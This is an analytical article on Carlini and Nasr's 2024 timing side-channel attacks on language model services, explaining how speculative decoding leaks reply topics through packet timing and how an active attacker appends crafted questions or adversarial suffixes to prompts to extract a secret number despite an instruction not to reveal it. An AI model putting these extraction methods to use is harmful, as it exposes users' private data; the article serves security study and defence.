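# Carlini and Nasr's 2024 Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference

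## Why can the speed of an encrypted reply reveal its content?

A chatbot's reply is usually encrypted when it crosses the internet, so someone who intercepts it cannot read it. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that the pace of the reply can still reveal something about its content, because some techniques make language models faster on easy text than on hard text. They used these timing differences to guess the topic of conversations with open-source models and with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and to tell specific prompts apart on Anthropic's Claude.

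Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, which means that information escapes through a system's behavior, such as its timing, rather than through its output.

### Tokens, streaming and encryption

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Each step needs the token chosen in the previous one, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

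A transformer (the design behind current language models) can check existing text by computing the probability of every token in one pass. For a short run of text, that pass takes about as long as producing a single new token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) explains that large models often spend their time moving numbers out of memory rather than doing arithmetic, so some extra arithmetic in the same pass adds little time.

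Most services also stream their replies, sending tokens as the model produces them so that the user can start reading before the reply is complete. Carlini and Nasr note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did this in 2024. Streaming makes the timing of packets on the network reflect the uneven pace at which the model generates tokens.

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, encrypts the text inside those packets but leaves their arrival times and sizes visible. In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, Rescorla (2026) warns that observers can analyse the length and timing of encrypted packets, and that this is particularly easy when the set of possible messages is small. TLS has no specific defence against such analysis, but it lets applications add padding, extra bytes that hide how much real text a packet carries.

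Timing can leak a reply's content only if the running time varies with that content, which is called data-dependent timing. If every token took the same time to produce, the gaps between packets would look much the same whatever the reply said. Packet sizes could still reveal something, and Carlini and Nasr mention separate work that found a leak through length in several language model services.

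### Speculative decoding, step by step

Speculative decoding is the example Carlini and Nasr explain in full. It pairs a large, slow target model, whose text the user is meant to receive, with a small, fast draft model. In each cycle, the draft model generates a few tokens, say five, one after another. The target model then scores all five in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, discards the rest, and puts its own token in the rejected one's place. If it accepts all five, the same pass yields a sixth token.

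The system decides whether to keep each drafted token x by comparing q(x), the probability that the draft model gave it, with p(x), the probability that the target model gives it. It keeps the token if p(x) is at least as large as q(x), and otherwise keeps it with probability p(x)/q(x). For example, a token with a probability of 0.8 under the draft model and 0.6 under the target model has a 75% chance of being kept. After a rejection, the target model draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too low a probability, in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Leviathan and colleagues proved that the resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text from the target model alone, so the method changes only the generation time and doesn't reduce quality.

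The chance that a drafted token is accepted is the sum, over all tokens x, of the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which is the overlap between the two models' predictions. A reply therefore comes faster when the small model predicts the large one more accurately, and its accuracy varies with the kind of text. Carlini and Nasr give the example that the token after "1 + 2 =" is easier to predict than the one after "log(53.5) =".

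Suppose the draft model takes 5 milliseconds (ms) per token and the target model takes 50 ms per pass. Drafting five tokens and checking them takes 75 ms, however many are accepted. If the target model accepts all five, the cycle yields six tokens, an average of 12.5 ms each. If it rejects the first, the cycle yields only one token in 75 ms, whereas the target model alone would have taken 50 ms. An outside observer sees a series of 75 ms pauses, each followed by a burst of one to six tokens.

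The average yield follows from a short sum. Let a be the acceptance rate, the chance that a drafted token survives, and k the number of drafted tokens. A cycle always yields one token. It yields a second if the first draft survives (probability a), a third if the first two survive (a²), and so on up to a^k:

expected tokens per cycle = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With k = 5, this gives about 4.7 tokens per cycle at an acceptance rate of 0.9 and about 2.0 at 0.5. If each cycle takes 75 ms, each token takes an average of 16 ms at the higher rate and 38 ms at the lower.

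The formula behind these figures assumes that every token has the same independent chance of acceptance, which Leviathan and colleagues call a simplification. The timing also assumes that checking six positions takes no longer than generating one token. According to *Speculative Decoding* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), this typically holds when a server handles few requests at once but may not hold when it handles many. In their tests of one variant on grade-school maths problems, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times to 1.21 times as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 128. The technique therefore speeds up a busy server less, and presumably leaks less information.

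Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates between about 0.5 and 0.9 for draft models about two orders of magnitude smaller than their targets, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. These ranges don't show how much the rate varies with content, because they mix differences between pairs of models with differences between texts. Only the differences between texts help an eavesdropper, since the user's topic doesn't change which models the service uses.

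In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) tested the same pair of small, older models on different tasks. The average acceptance rate was 0.565 for chat, 0.538 for code and 0.518 for competition algebra. In the illustrative set-up above, the narrow gap between chat and algebra comes to about 3 ms per token. Acceptance varies far more from one token to the next than it does between tasks, so an observer would need many tokens to detect the difference.

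Individual requests differ much more than these averages do. Liu and colleagues let a draft model propose up to 20 tokens at a time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Even among requests that were all code edits, the average number of tokens produced per step ranged from 5.6 to 18.3. A particular prompt should therefore be easier to recognise from its timing than a topic.

### Which speed-ups leak

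Carlini and Nasr sorted eleven ways of making language models more efficient by whether their speed depends on the input. Three do not leak information this way, because they save the same amount of time on easy and hard tokens. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, quantization does the arithmetic at lower precision, and FlashAttention rearranges part of the computation to suit the hardware's memory.

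The other eight are speculative decoding and seven methods that also spend less time on predictable text. Medusa adds extra prediction heads to the main model to guess several tokens ahead, so it needs no separate draft model. Lookahead decoding guesses a block of future tokens at once and revises the block until it stops changing, using sequences from earlier guesses to finish sooner. A model trained with Mixture of Depths skips some of its own layers when a token does not seem to need them, instead of guessing ahead.

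Carlini and Nasr marked five of the eight methods as vulnerable after testing public code. They found no public implementation of the other three, Mixture of Depths, Speculative Streaming and parallel decoding, so they judged those from their algorithms. The paper is slightly inconsistent here, because its account of the experiments lists Speculative Streaming and parallel decoding among the methods tested. The judgement is still easy to believe, because a method that saves time only on some inputs must take longer on the others.

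Companies rarely disclose which of these methods they use, but an attacker does not need to know. The attack only requires that replies to different prompts have measurably different timing patterns, which anyone with an account can check.

### Who is watching, and what counts as success

One of the two forms of attack is passive, meaning the adversary watches traffic without changing it. Carlini and Nasr give the examples of a malicious internet provider, someone who has broken into a router along the path, and someone with a device on the same wireless network. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), an attack on the same kind of traffic, involves almost the same adversaries, with a nation-state at the level of the internet provider. None of these adversaries needs to break the encryption or gain access to the AI company's servers.

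An active adversary controls part of the prompt and sees the timing of the reply but not its text. Carlini and Nasr concede that this assumption may seem extremely strong. Their example is a company that sells a research tool built on another company's language model. The user's input stays private on their device, but the tool's maker writes the template that surrounds it, can have the device send many variations, and can time the responses. Such an adversary may try to recover a secret in the prompt, such as a phone number, and not just the topic.

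Carlini and Nasr define success for both through a game, which can use any yes-or-no question about a conversation. The question can be broad ("is this about medical advice?") or narrow ("does this message contain the number 527?"). The user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message for which the answer is yes or one for which it is no. The model then streams its reply. The game assumes perfect encryption, so the adversary gets only the times at which the pieces of the reply were sent. The adversary wins by guessing the answer correctly more than half the time.

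Carlini and Nasr also give the adversary black-box access to the service, meaning it can send a limited number of queries as any customer would. The adversary can therefore collect timings from many medical and coding conversations in advance and train a classifier on them. Some of the paper's attacks on commercial services also use packet sizes, which are not part of the game. Packet sizes can leak information on their own, because a server that puts several accepted tokens into one packet makes that packet larger, as *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes.

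The coin flip gives a clean definition, but the test favors the attacker, because half of all conversations in the game have the property the attacker is looking for. Real traffic is seldom split so evenly. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns a sensitive topic, and a classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Among a thousand conversations, it would flag about one correctly and about a hundred wrongly, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true. Winning the game therefore proves that information leaks, but not that an attacker could pick out the right people among many users.

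### Milliseconds instead of microseconds

*Time and Time Again* (Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef, 2026) dates timing attacks to 1996, when Paul Kocher extracted cryptographic keys by timing the operations that used them. Measuring a device such as a smartcard directly is fairly easy, but timing attacks over a network have a reputation for being difficult. Packet travel times vary across the internet, and this jitter can hide the tiny difference the attacker is looking for. Attackers usually repeat the measurement many times and average the results, but this is slow, and a server can block it by limiting requests.

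Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, found that careful filtering of the jitter let them time events across the internet to within 15 to 100 microseconds. A classical target, such as whether a piece of data was already in a processor's fast cache, may involve a smaller difference, of a microsecond or so. Timing differences in language models can be much larger. The illustrative gap between 16 and 38 ms per token is 22 ms, more than 200 times the 100-microsecond limit.

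Streaming also helps the eavesdropper, because a reply of several hundred tokens provides a long series of timing measurements, whereas a classical attacker gets one per request. The eavesdropper measures the inter-packet delay, the time between the arrival of one packet and the next, so a constant travel time cancels out and only its fluctuations (jitter) add noise. A passive eavesdropper cannot, however, ask the victim to repeat the question. Jitter of a few milliseconds would hardly affect a 22 ms gap, but it could hide a 3 ms gap unless the reply were long.

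### Forerunners

Carlini and Nasr present their work as old methods applied to a new target. The closest precedent is website fingerprinting, in which an observer identifies the site someone is visiting over an encrypted connection by comparing the traffic with recordings of known sites. *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes the same kind of adversary, who can link traffic to a particular user and watch it but not alter it. Other researchers had used traffic patterns to identify the language of encrypted internet phone calls, and even phrases spoken in them.

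Earlier work on image recognition had also linked timing to difficulty. In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, a paper from a February 2024 security conference, Akinsanya and Brennan studied classifiers that stop early when an image is easy. One classifier sorted photographs of skin moles into benign and malignant, and it tended to finish sooner on benign ones. From response time alone, an attacker on the same local network could correctly guess the class of about 70% of the images, compared with 50% by chance. For the fastest group of images, the figure was 83%. The same attack did no better than chance against AlexNet, the ordinary network they had adapted to stop early.

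## What could an eavesdropper learn from timing in 2024?

Carlini and Nasr tried the passive attack on open-source models that they ran themselves, then on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models, and finally on the ChatGPT website. To learn which of two prompts a victim sends, for example, the adversary first sends each prompt about 100 times, records the delays between packets in the replies, and fits a classifier to them. The adversary then records the delays in the victim's reply as it crosses the network and uses the classifier to estimate which prompt's recordings they resemble more.

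The classifier in most of the experiments was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of measurements as a blend of several bell curves. A single bell curve would fit the bursts and pauses of speculative decoding badly. The adversary fits one mixture to each prompt's delays and checks which of the two mixtures makes the victim's delays more probable. It can also require a wide margin before flagging a case, which usually raises precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and lowers recall (the share of true cases that are flagged).

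### Open-source servers

For the first experiments, Carlini and Nasr served the models with FastChat, a popular program for running a language model as an online service. FastChat uses unencrypted HTTP, so they placed a proxy in front of it to let the victim connect over HTTPS. The victim's software ran on a separate cloud machine. The adversary captured all of that machine's traffic, used addresses to pick out the packets exchanged with the model's server, and kept only their arrival times.

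The simplest test used two prompts, "generate a sequence of 50 random numbers" and "generate the first 50 numbers in order". The adversary could tell them apart nearly 100% of the time with every speed-up method tested. Carlini and Nasr requested 150 tokens of output each time so that reply length could not reveal the prompt.

These prompts are close to a best case for the attacker. A small draft model can count almost perfectly but can rarely predict random numbers, so one reply should come much faster than the other. The test confirms that encryption does not hide the timing signal, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use, where an eavesdropper rarely knows that a message must be one of two possibilities.

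The evidence is firmest for speculative decoding, Medusa, SpecInfer (which checks a tree of guesses from several small models) and consistency language models (which have extra training in predicting whole blocks of tokens). Only these four methods both appear in the description of the set-up and are marked as tested in the paper's comparison table. Carlini and Nasr refer to five methods, but the description lists six. The six include two of the three methods that the table marks as having no public code, but not lookahead decoding, which the table marks as tested.

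In a more realistic test, the adversary tried to tell whether a conversation was about medicine or programming. Each simulated user began by listing symptoms or describing a coding task. ChatGPT then wrote the user's follow-up messages for eight rounds, and the adversary timed only the replies of the model under attack. The classifier was trained on one set of conversations and tested on another. By the end of the conversations, it identified the topic correctly 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method.

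Accuracy rose considerably as the conversations went on, because each reply added evidence. For example, if a classifier judged single replies correctly 70% of the time and made its errors independently, a majority vote over nine replies would be right about 90% of the time. This helps explain how a small average difference in speed between topics can still reveal the topic.

The spread from 89.5% to 99.8% can't be used to rank the methods because, as Carlini and Nasr point out, several of them need specially trained models, so the underlying model often changed along with the method. A single chatbot also wrote the follow-up messages, and its text is probably more uniform than text from many different people, which may have made the two topics easier to separate.

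### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

Carlini and Nasr did not know which speed-ups the commercial services used, so they first checked whether GPT-4 ran faster on easy text. They sent it easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test whether a number is prime. They measured how long each reply took to reach 100 tokens, so that differences in reply length would not affect the comparison.

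The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 and January 2024 at half the price, were about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones. The full release of April 2024 was twice as fast on easy requests. A model that did the same work for every token would not show such a gap, so this is good evidence that OpenAI had adopted some technique with data-dependent timing, though it does not show which one.

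"Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference" then tested the attack on the two number prompts, this time through OpenAI's API, which lets other software query its models. The adversary collected 250 replies to each prompt in advance and tried to classify another 500. On GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested, it was right 94.7% of the time. With a strict threshold, it could label half of the cases without a mistake.

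A token-by-token plot of the delays shows where the difference came from. For roughly the first 50 tokens, replies that counted in order and replies that gave random numbers had similar timing. After that, the counting replies changed to a repeating pattern of one delay followed by two very fast tokens, while the random-number replies continued as before. Carlini and Nasr infer that the service had switched from one way of generating text to another. Speculative decoding would produce the new pattern, but so could other methods that guess ahead.

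Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, at first seemed much harder to attack. The adversary told two prompts apart only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUPRC, which measures a classifier's performance across all its thresholds and is 100% for a perfect one, was below 70%.

The reason was that Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. If four tokens are ready at 0, 20, 80 and 100 ms and the server sends them separately, an eavesdropper sees gaps of 20, 60 and 20 ms. If the server combines the second and third, the eavesdropper sees gaps of 80 and 20 ms, and every later packet moves up one place in the sequence. The grouping varied between runs, so two replies with identical token timing could look quite different on the network, and the classifier was comparing delays that belonged to different tokens.

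Carlini and Nasr solved this problem using packet sizes. Anthropic's server wrapped each token in its own block of data, about 150 bytes long, so a packet with two tokens was visibly larger than a packet with one. The sizes fell into distinct clusters, and they fitted a bell curve to each cluster and used the best match to estimate how many tokens a packet held. In the example above, the adversary would learn that the 80 ms gap covered two tokens and that the next packet held the fourth. Lining up the delays this way raised both accuracy and AUPRC to 100%.

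Encryption hid neither the sizes nor the times, so a passive eavesdropper could still carry out this attack. But the 100% figure depends on using two side channels together, and the attack achieved 60% with timing alone.

Within each family, the attack worked better on larger models, with more success on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and rising success across Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It also improved with each of three successive GPT-4 releases, which fits the growing gap in speed between easy and hard requests. Both trends are plausible because a company has more to gain from speeding up an expensive model. However, the evidence covers only a handful of models, and Carlini and Nasr could only use the release date as a crude stand-in for how heavily a company had optimised each one.

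### How long a timing signature lasted

A classifier trained on today's timings may fail later if the company changes its servers. Carlini and Nasr trained the attack on a single day and repeated it for a month on four models. On Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, the attack stayed as accurate as on the first day. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy remained high for most of the month and then suddenly fell to chance, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model. On GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy declined gradually. Frequent small changes to the servers or shifts in how heavily customers used them could explain this.

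An active eavesdropper could cope with this by making new recordings every few days, since a few hundred short queries cost little. Old traffic is harder to exploit, because someone who stored a victim's packets in 2024 without also recording known prompts at about the same time could not collect the matching signatures later.

The tested models have been retired or are being phased out. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from the ChatGPT website on February 13, 2026, and its *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and for the June 2023 and April 2024 releases of GPT-4.

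### The ChatGPT website

Most people use ChatGPT through its website or app rather than the API, and the website adds software between the model and the user that could disturb the timing. Carlini and Nasr therefore automated a web browser to use the site as a person would, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT's traffic passed through Cloudflare, which relays connections for many websites, so the adversary recorded all traffic between the browser and Cloudflare's network. If a real victim had other pages open, the recording might also include unrelated traffic.

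Carlini and Nasr ran two experiments. In one, the browser sent 40 different questions about medicine or programming, 20 times each. In the other, it sent requests for three-paragraph stories in ten widely used languages, 300 times per language. To stop the classifier from relying on the length of the reply, they used only the first 400 packets and threw out any recording with fewer.

The Gaussian mixture model did poorly here, with success rates below 30%. (That figure must refer to the ten languages, because guessing between two topics would succeed about half the time.) Carlini and Nasr replaced the model with a small convolutional neural network, a classifier that learns to detect short patterns anywhere in a sequence, and gave it both the inter-packet delays and the packet sizes. From a single reply, the network identified the topic correctly 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o.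 It identified the language correctly 49% and 48% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were especially easy to recognise.

These results do not show how much timing contributed. Packet sizes alone could reveal a good deal about language, because the standard text encoding uses one byte for most English letters, two for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters. That cannot be the whole explanation, since German uses almost the same letters as English. Microsoft later found that sizes revealed more than timing on most of the services it tested. Further attacks on ChatGPT also combined clues. One announced by the IACR (2025), the international association of cryptography researchers, used token sizes and signs of server-side speed-ups to predict private attributes in medical and financial applications with 50% to 90% accuracy.

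### Known questions and new ones

Carlini and Nasr do not say whether they tested the network on different website questions from the ones they trained it on. They had 20 recordings of each of the 40 questions. If they used recordings of the same question for both training and testing, the network could have learned to recognise individual questions rather than topics. It would then do worse on new questions, which are mostly what a real eavesdropper would see.

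*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested an attack that used packet sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Against a method that drafts text by looking it up in a store of earlier conversations, the attack was 100% accurate when the attacker had trained on the exact questions, and 40% accurate when the user asked rephrased versions. Against a method that uses a small draft model, accuracy fell from 49% to 20%. The attack still beat guessing on rephrased questions, but more than half of its accuracy had depended on knowing the exact wording.

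Later work suggests that timing can also reveal the broad topic of questions the classifier wasn't trained on, which is a different task from picking one question out of 50. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted 60 prompts into six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematical reasoning. For each of ten open models, they trained a classifier on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12. Using only the replies, the classifiers named the right category 67.4% of the time on average, and 55.4% with timing alone. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

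In that experiment, the size of the user's request was enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time, because the prompts in some categories happened to be longer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore left the requests out of their main test. They also did not isolate speculative decoding, since the delays they measured also reflect how the server divides text into packets. Their result makes it likely that the ChatGPT website leaked something about topics in 2024, and not just about 40 particular questions. How far the 79% and 82% would fall on new questions is unknown.

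### When the topic is rare

The website tests also gave the adversary a short list of about equally common possibilities, and here too a classifier looking for a rare topic would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of chats are medical and that the classifier is right 82% of the time on both medical and other chats. Among 10,000 chats, it would correctly flag 82 of the 100 medical ones and wrongly flag 1,782 (18%) of the other 9,900. Only about 4% of the flagged chats would be medical.

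In general, if p is the share of chats on the topic, r is the recall and f is the share of other chats that the classifier flags by mistake:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When the topic is rare, f matters far more than r. For half of the flagged chats to be medical in this example, f would have to fall from 18% to about 0.8%. Accuracy on open-source servers ranged from 89.5% to 99.8%. If p is 1% and accuracy is the same on both classes, those figures give precisions of about 8% and 83%.

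Even this calculation may overstate how well the attack works, because it assumes that the classifier mistakes other chats for medical ones as rarely as it mistook programming questions for them. Programming replies contain code, which sets them apart, but advice on diet or exercise may look much more like medical advice. Carlini and Nasr describe the open-source version of their topic test as only partly realistic, because real users can talk about anything.

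An eavesdropper can respond by flagging only the clearest cases. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting (2018)* recommends this approach for identifying visits to websites, because an attacker can act on an alarm only if it is probably true. Even moderate recall may then worry people who need privacy. The GPT-3.5 result, with half of the cases labelled and no mistakes, also trades some recall for precision.

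In 2025, Microsoft applied this reasoning to a much rarer target, using packet sizes as well as timing. It looked for questions about whether money laundering is legal, and held back 20 of its 100 phrasings for testing. It then projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated questions for every one on the topic. For 17 of 28 models, the attack was projected to find 5% to 20% of the questions on the topic with no false positives.

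Such a projection is fragile because it depends on seeing no false alarms in a limited test. For several models, precision dropped from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce exactly that drop. The target was also one question in many wordings, rather than a broader topic such as medicine.

Watching one person for longer could help the eavesdropper more than a better classifier would. Suppose a conversation has a 1% chance of being medical. One reply flagged by the 82% classifier raises that chance to 4%. If the classifier's errors are independent, three flagged replies in a row raise it to 49%, and four raise it to 81%. But the errors may well be correlated, because a conversation about recipes that resembles medical advice in its first reply will probably resemble it in the fourth as well. Carlini and Nasr did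 not test longer conversations on the ChatGPT website because the site was difficult to automate.

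## Could an attacker who adds text to a prompt recover a secret in it?

An active attacker can make the victim's software send the same private message many times with different added text, and can choose that text so that the timing of the reply depends on the secret. A passive eavesdropper is limited to whatever the victim happens to send.

In Carlini and Nasr's example, the attacker makes a research tool built on another firm's model. The user's device sends the finished prompt directly to that model, so the attacker can observe only the timing, not the question or the reply.

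Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a badly built site pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can add commands to it. The attack is "blind" when the site does not display the data the attacker wants. According to OWASP's *Blind SQL Injection*, a guide from a software-security foundation, the attacker can then ask the database true-or-false questions. In the time-based version, the attacker tells the database to wait ten seconds if the first letter of the database's name is A, then tries B, and so on. A slow response means yes, and with enough questions the attacker can recover whole passwords.

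A language model has no command for waiting, but an attacker could instead tell it to write a long story if the secret begins with 7 and a single word otherwise. Any model that followed this instruction would reveal whether the secret begins with 7 through the length of its reply, with or without speculative decoding. Carlini and Nasr's attacks use a subtler signal, the speed of individual tokens, which remains even when every reply has the same length.

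The scenario is narrow. A company that writes the software on a user's device could usually have it upload the question, which is much easier than timing replies. The timing attack makes sense only if something prevents this, such as an outside audit of the software. An attacker could also plant text in a document the model will later read, as Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) assume for a different attack in *Speedbumps*. But that attacker would still have to watch the victim's traffic and get the same secret into many prompts, each with different added text.

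### Picking one prompt out of a thousand

In the first attack, the victim's prompt was one of 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions for language models. Carlini and Nasr wrote 100 instructions to add to it, such as "speak like a pirate when answering". They sent all 100,000 combinations to the model, recorded the delays between packets for the first 100 tokens of each reply, and trained one classifier per instruction. The attacker then adds each instruction in turn to the victim's unknown question and combines the classifiers' guesses.

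This identified the question perfectly with all five of the speed-up methods they tested. Twenty added instructions were enough if they ignored network latency.

Many weak guesses can make a strong one because independent evidence multiplies. Suppose that each reply's timing is twice as probable under the true question as under any particular wrong one. A single reply then raises the probability of the true question only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. After n independent replies, the probability is:

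2^n / (2^n + 999)

This comes to about 51% after ten replies and 99.9% after twenty. Varying the instruction also helps more than repeating the same prompt, which only averages out noise. Two questions whose plain answers have similar timing may have different timing when the model answers like a pirate.

The attack requires a complete list of candidates, because the attacker must record every question in advance. It also depends on how much the model's wording varies between recordings, which Carlini and Nasr do not report. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, the accuracy of a packet-size attack on 50 known questions fell from 77.6% to 24% when the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, from 0.3 to 1.0.

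### A question that only the larger model can answer

A secret such as a phone number does not come from a short list, so Carlini and Nasr designed a second attack for speculative decoding. It exploits what they call a capability gap, meaning the large target model can answer some questions that the small draft model cannot.

The secret in their experiment was a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the prompt containing it told the model not to reveal it. They point out that an attacker who could read the replies would probably trick the model into revealing the number. The attacker guesses the first digit and adds a yes-or-no question about whether the guess is right. With the best question they found, the draft model answered "no" whatever the number was, while the target model nearly always answered correctly.

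If the guess is wrong, both models output "no" and the target model accepts the drafted token. If the guess is right, the target model gives "yes" a higher probability and will almost certainly reject the drafted "no". For example, if the draft model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and the target model gives it 0.02, the chance of acceptance is 0.02/0.95, or about 2%.

The timing of the second token shows which of these happened. In the earlier example, a cycle of drafting and checking takes 75 ms, so the first token arrives after 75 ms either way. If the target model accepts the first token, the same pass also provides the second, which follows immediately. If it rejects the first token, the system starts a new cycle, and the second token arrives 75 ms later. This delay means that the guess was right.

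An easy question doesn't work, because two models that both answer correctly always agree, and the second token comes quickly whatever the secret is. The attacker needs added text t that makes the reply time T differ as much as possible between messages m for which the guess is true and those for which it is false:

maximise | average T(m + t) when true − average T(m + t) when false |

Carlini and Nasr automated the search for such a question. They started with a plain one, had GPT-4o rephrase it, scored each new version on 1,000 random numbers, and kept the ten best for the next round. Ten rounds produced 910 candidates. The calls to GPT-4o cost about $0.20, and the scoring took less than an hour on one data-centre GPU.

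With the plain question, the attacker could tell whether a guess was right only 56.2% of the time. The best rephrasing raised this to 97.2% for a target model with 7 billion parameters and a draft model with about 2 billion. With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter draft, the search for rephrasings reached 99.3%. The smaller pair's draft model always answered "no", so the remaining errors with that pair came from the target model's wrong answers about the number.

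Carlini and Nasr scored the questions by querying the target and draft models directly, rather than timing packets on a network. The 97.2% is therefore how often the two models' answers would produce the right delay. A 75 ms pause would stand out against a few milliseconds of jitter, so an observer on a quiet network might do almost as well, but they did not test this.

Direct access also made the search easier. An outsider attacking a commercial service could not query its draft model separately and would have to score each phrasing by timing replies. Repeating the search in full would take 910,000 queries, although smaller samples would probably rule out the worst phrasings.

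### From one digit to a card number

Carlini and Nasr write in their abstract that an active adversary can use a "boosting attack" to recover personal information, such as phone or credit card numbers, from open-source systems. In February 2026, the security blog Schneier on Security reprinted the abstract in a post titled *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, without the details of the experiment.

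The experiments support a weaker claim. The set-up for the boosting attack, which combines many weak guesses, used known questions. The attack on secret numbers used the capability gap, and its reported success rates are for a question about the first digit of a number no larger than 1,000. Carlini and Nasr describe repeating the process for the other digits and say it sometimes fails, but give no success rate for a complete number.

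A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how errors would build up. Nine yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a digit, since nine "no" answers leave only the tenth possible value. If each answer is right 97.2% of the time and errors are independent, all nine will be right with probability 0.972^9, or about 77%. For a 16-digit card number, all 144 answers have to be right.

| Success rate per question | One digit | 10-digit phone number | 16-digit card number |
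|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 77% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 99.3% | 94% | 53% | 36% |

With the smaller pair of models, a single pass of the attack would recover a full card number less than 2% of the time. It would succeed much more often with the larger pair.

These figures understate the attacker's chances in one respect, because the attacker can notice some mistakes. If two values for the same digit both get a "yes", the attacker knows that at least one answer is wrong and has only two likely values left. The last digit of a card number is also a checksum calculated from the others, so checking it would reveal any single wrong digit.

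The attacker could also ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If errors are independent, this would reduce the error rate from 2.8% to about 0.2% per question and raise the chance of recovering all 16 digits to about 72%. Errors from network jitter are mostly random, so repetition would help with those. But if the target model misjudges a particular number in the same way each time, repeating the question won't correct the mistake. Rephrasing the question might avoid some of these errors, unless the model fails on the same numbers with every phrasing.

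The figures are too optimistic in another respect, because they assume that every digit is as easy to find as the first. The target model would have to find, say, the eleventh digit of a long number, and a 7-billion-parameter model may well get that wrong more often than it would the first.

Carlini and Nasr propose narrowing the secret down to a few thousand possibilities and then using the first attack to find the right one. This is plausible but harder than it sounds, because the 1,000 Alpaca questions lead to very different replies, whereas two prompts that differ in one digit of a card number might produce almost the same story about a unicorn. Carlini and Nasr refer to a "secret number" when they report the first attack's perfect score, but they describe only questions in the set-up. Later attacks, which *Mirage* (2026) is designed to stop, recover prompt text by timing caches. This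 is a different mechanism, so their success isn't evidence that the proposed attack would work.

### The failed gradient search

Carlini and Nasr also considered a stronger attacker who has the models' weights. They used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that changes a model's behaviour when added to a prompt. GCG uses gradients to estimate which single-token substitutions would help, tests a batch of them and keeps the best.

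Gradients need a quantity that changes smoothly, but the system either accepts a token or rejects it, so the reply time jumps between fast and slow. Carlini and Nasr replaced it with a smooth stand-in:

difficulty(x) = P_target(y | x) − P_draft(y | x)

Here x is the full prompt and y is the answer that should separate the two cases, such as "yes". A larger difference means the two models disagree more about that answer.

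When the victim's prompt came from a small known set, GCG found a working suffix in under 100 iterations, or less than half an hour on one GPU. It failed on the secret numbers, where none of the suffixes it found worked reliably across a large range of possible prompts.

The failure surprised Carlini and Nasr because the rephrased questions already did what the suffix was supposed to do, so they knew a solution existed. Adversarial suffixes had also worked on new prompts in other settings. They concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak and needed more work. The result is therefore poor evidence that access to the model's weights wouldn't help an attacker.

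Gradient-based methods have since become better at controlling the speed of speculative decoding. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Mistletoe*, used gradients to find suffixes that make the target model reject more drafted tokens, though they optimised a new suffix for each prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, searched for one suffix that would work across many prompts. On a benchmark of school maths problems, an adapted version of GCG increased the average reply time by 37.5%, and their own method by 62.3%.

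Jones and colleagues also tested their suffixes on prompts not used in the search. In the strongest case, a 20-token suffix made the target model run 3.2 times as many passes per token when summarising news articles. Gradient search can thus produce timing effects that carry over to new prompts, which Carlini and Nasr could not achieve for secret numbers. But these suffixes aim to slow down every reply, and an attacker learns nothing about a secret from a delay that occurs whatever the secret is. To steal a number, an attacker would need a suffix that causes a rejection when the guess is right and an acceptance when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues did not search for such suffixes.

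## How well does the attack survive network noise and defences?

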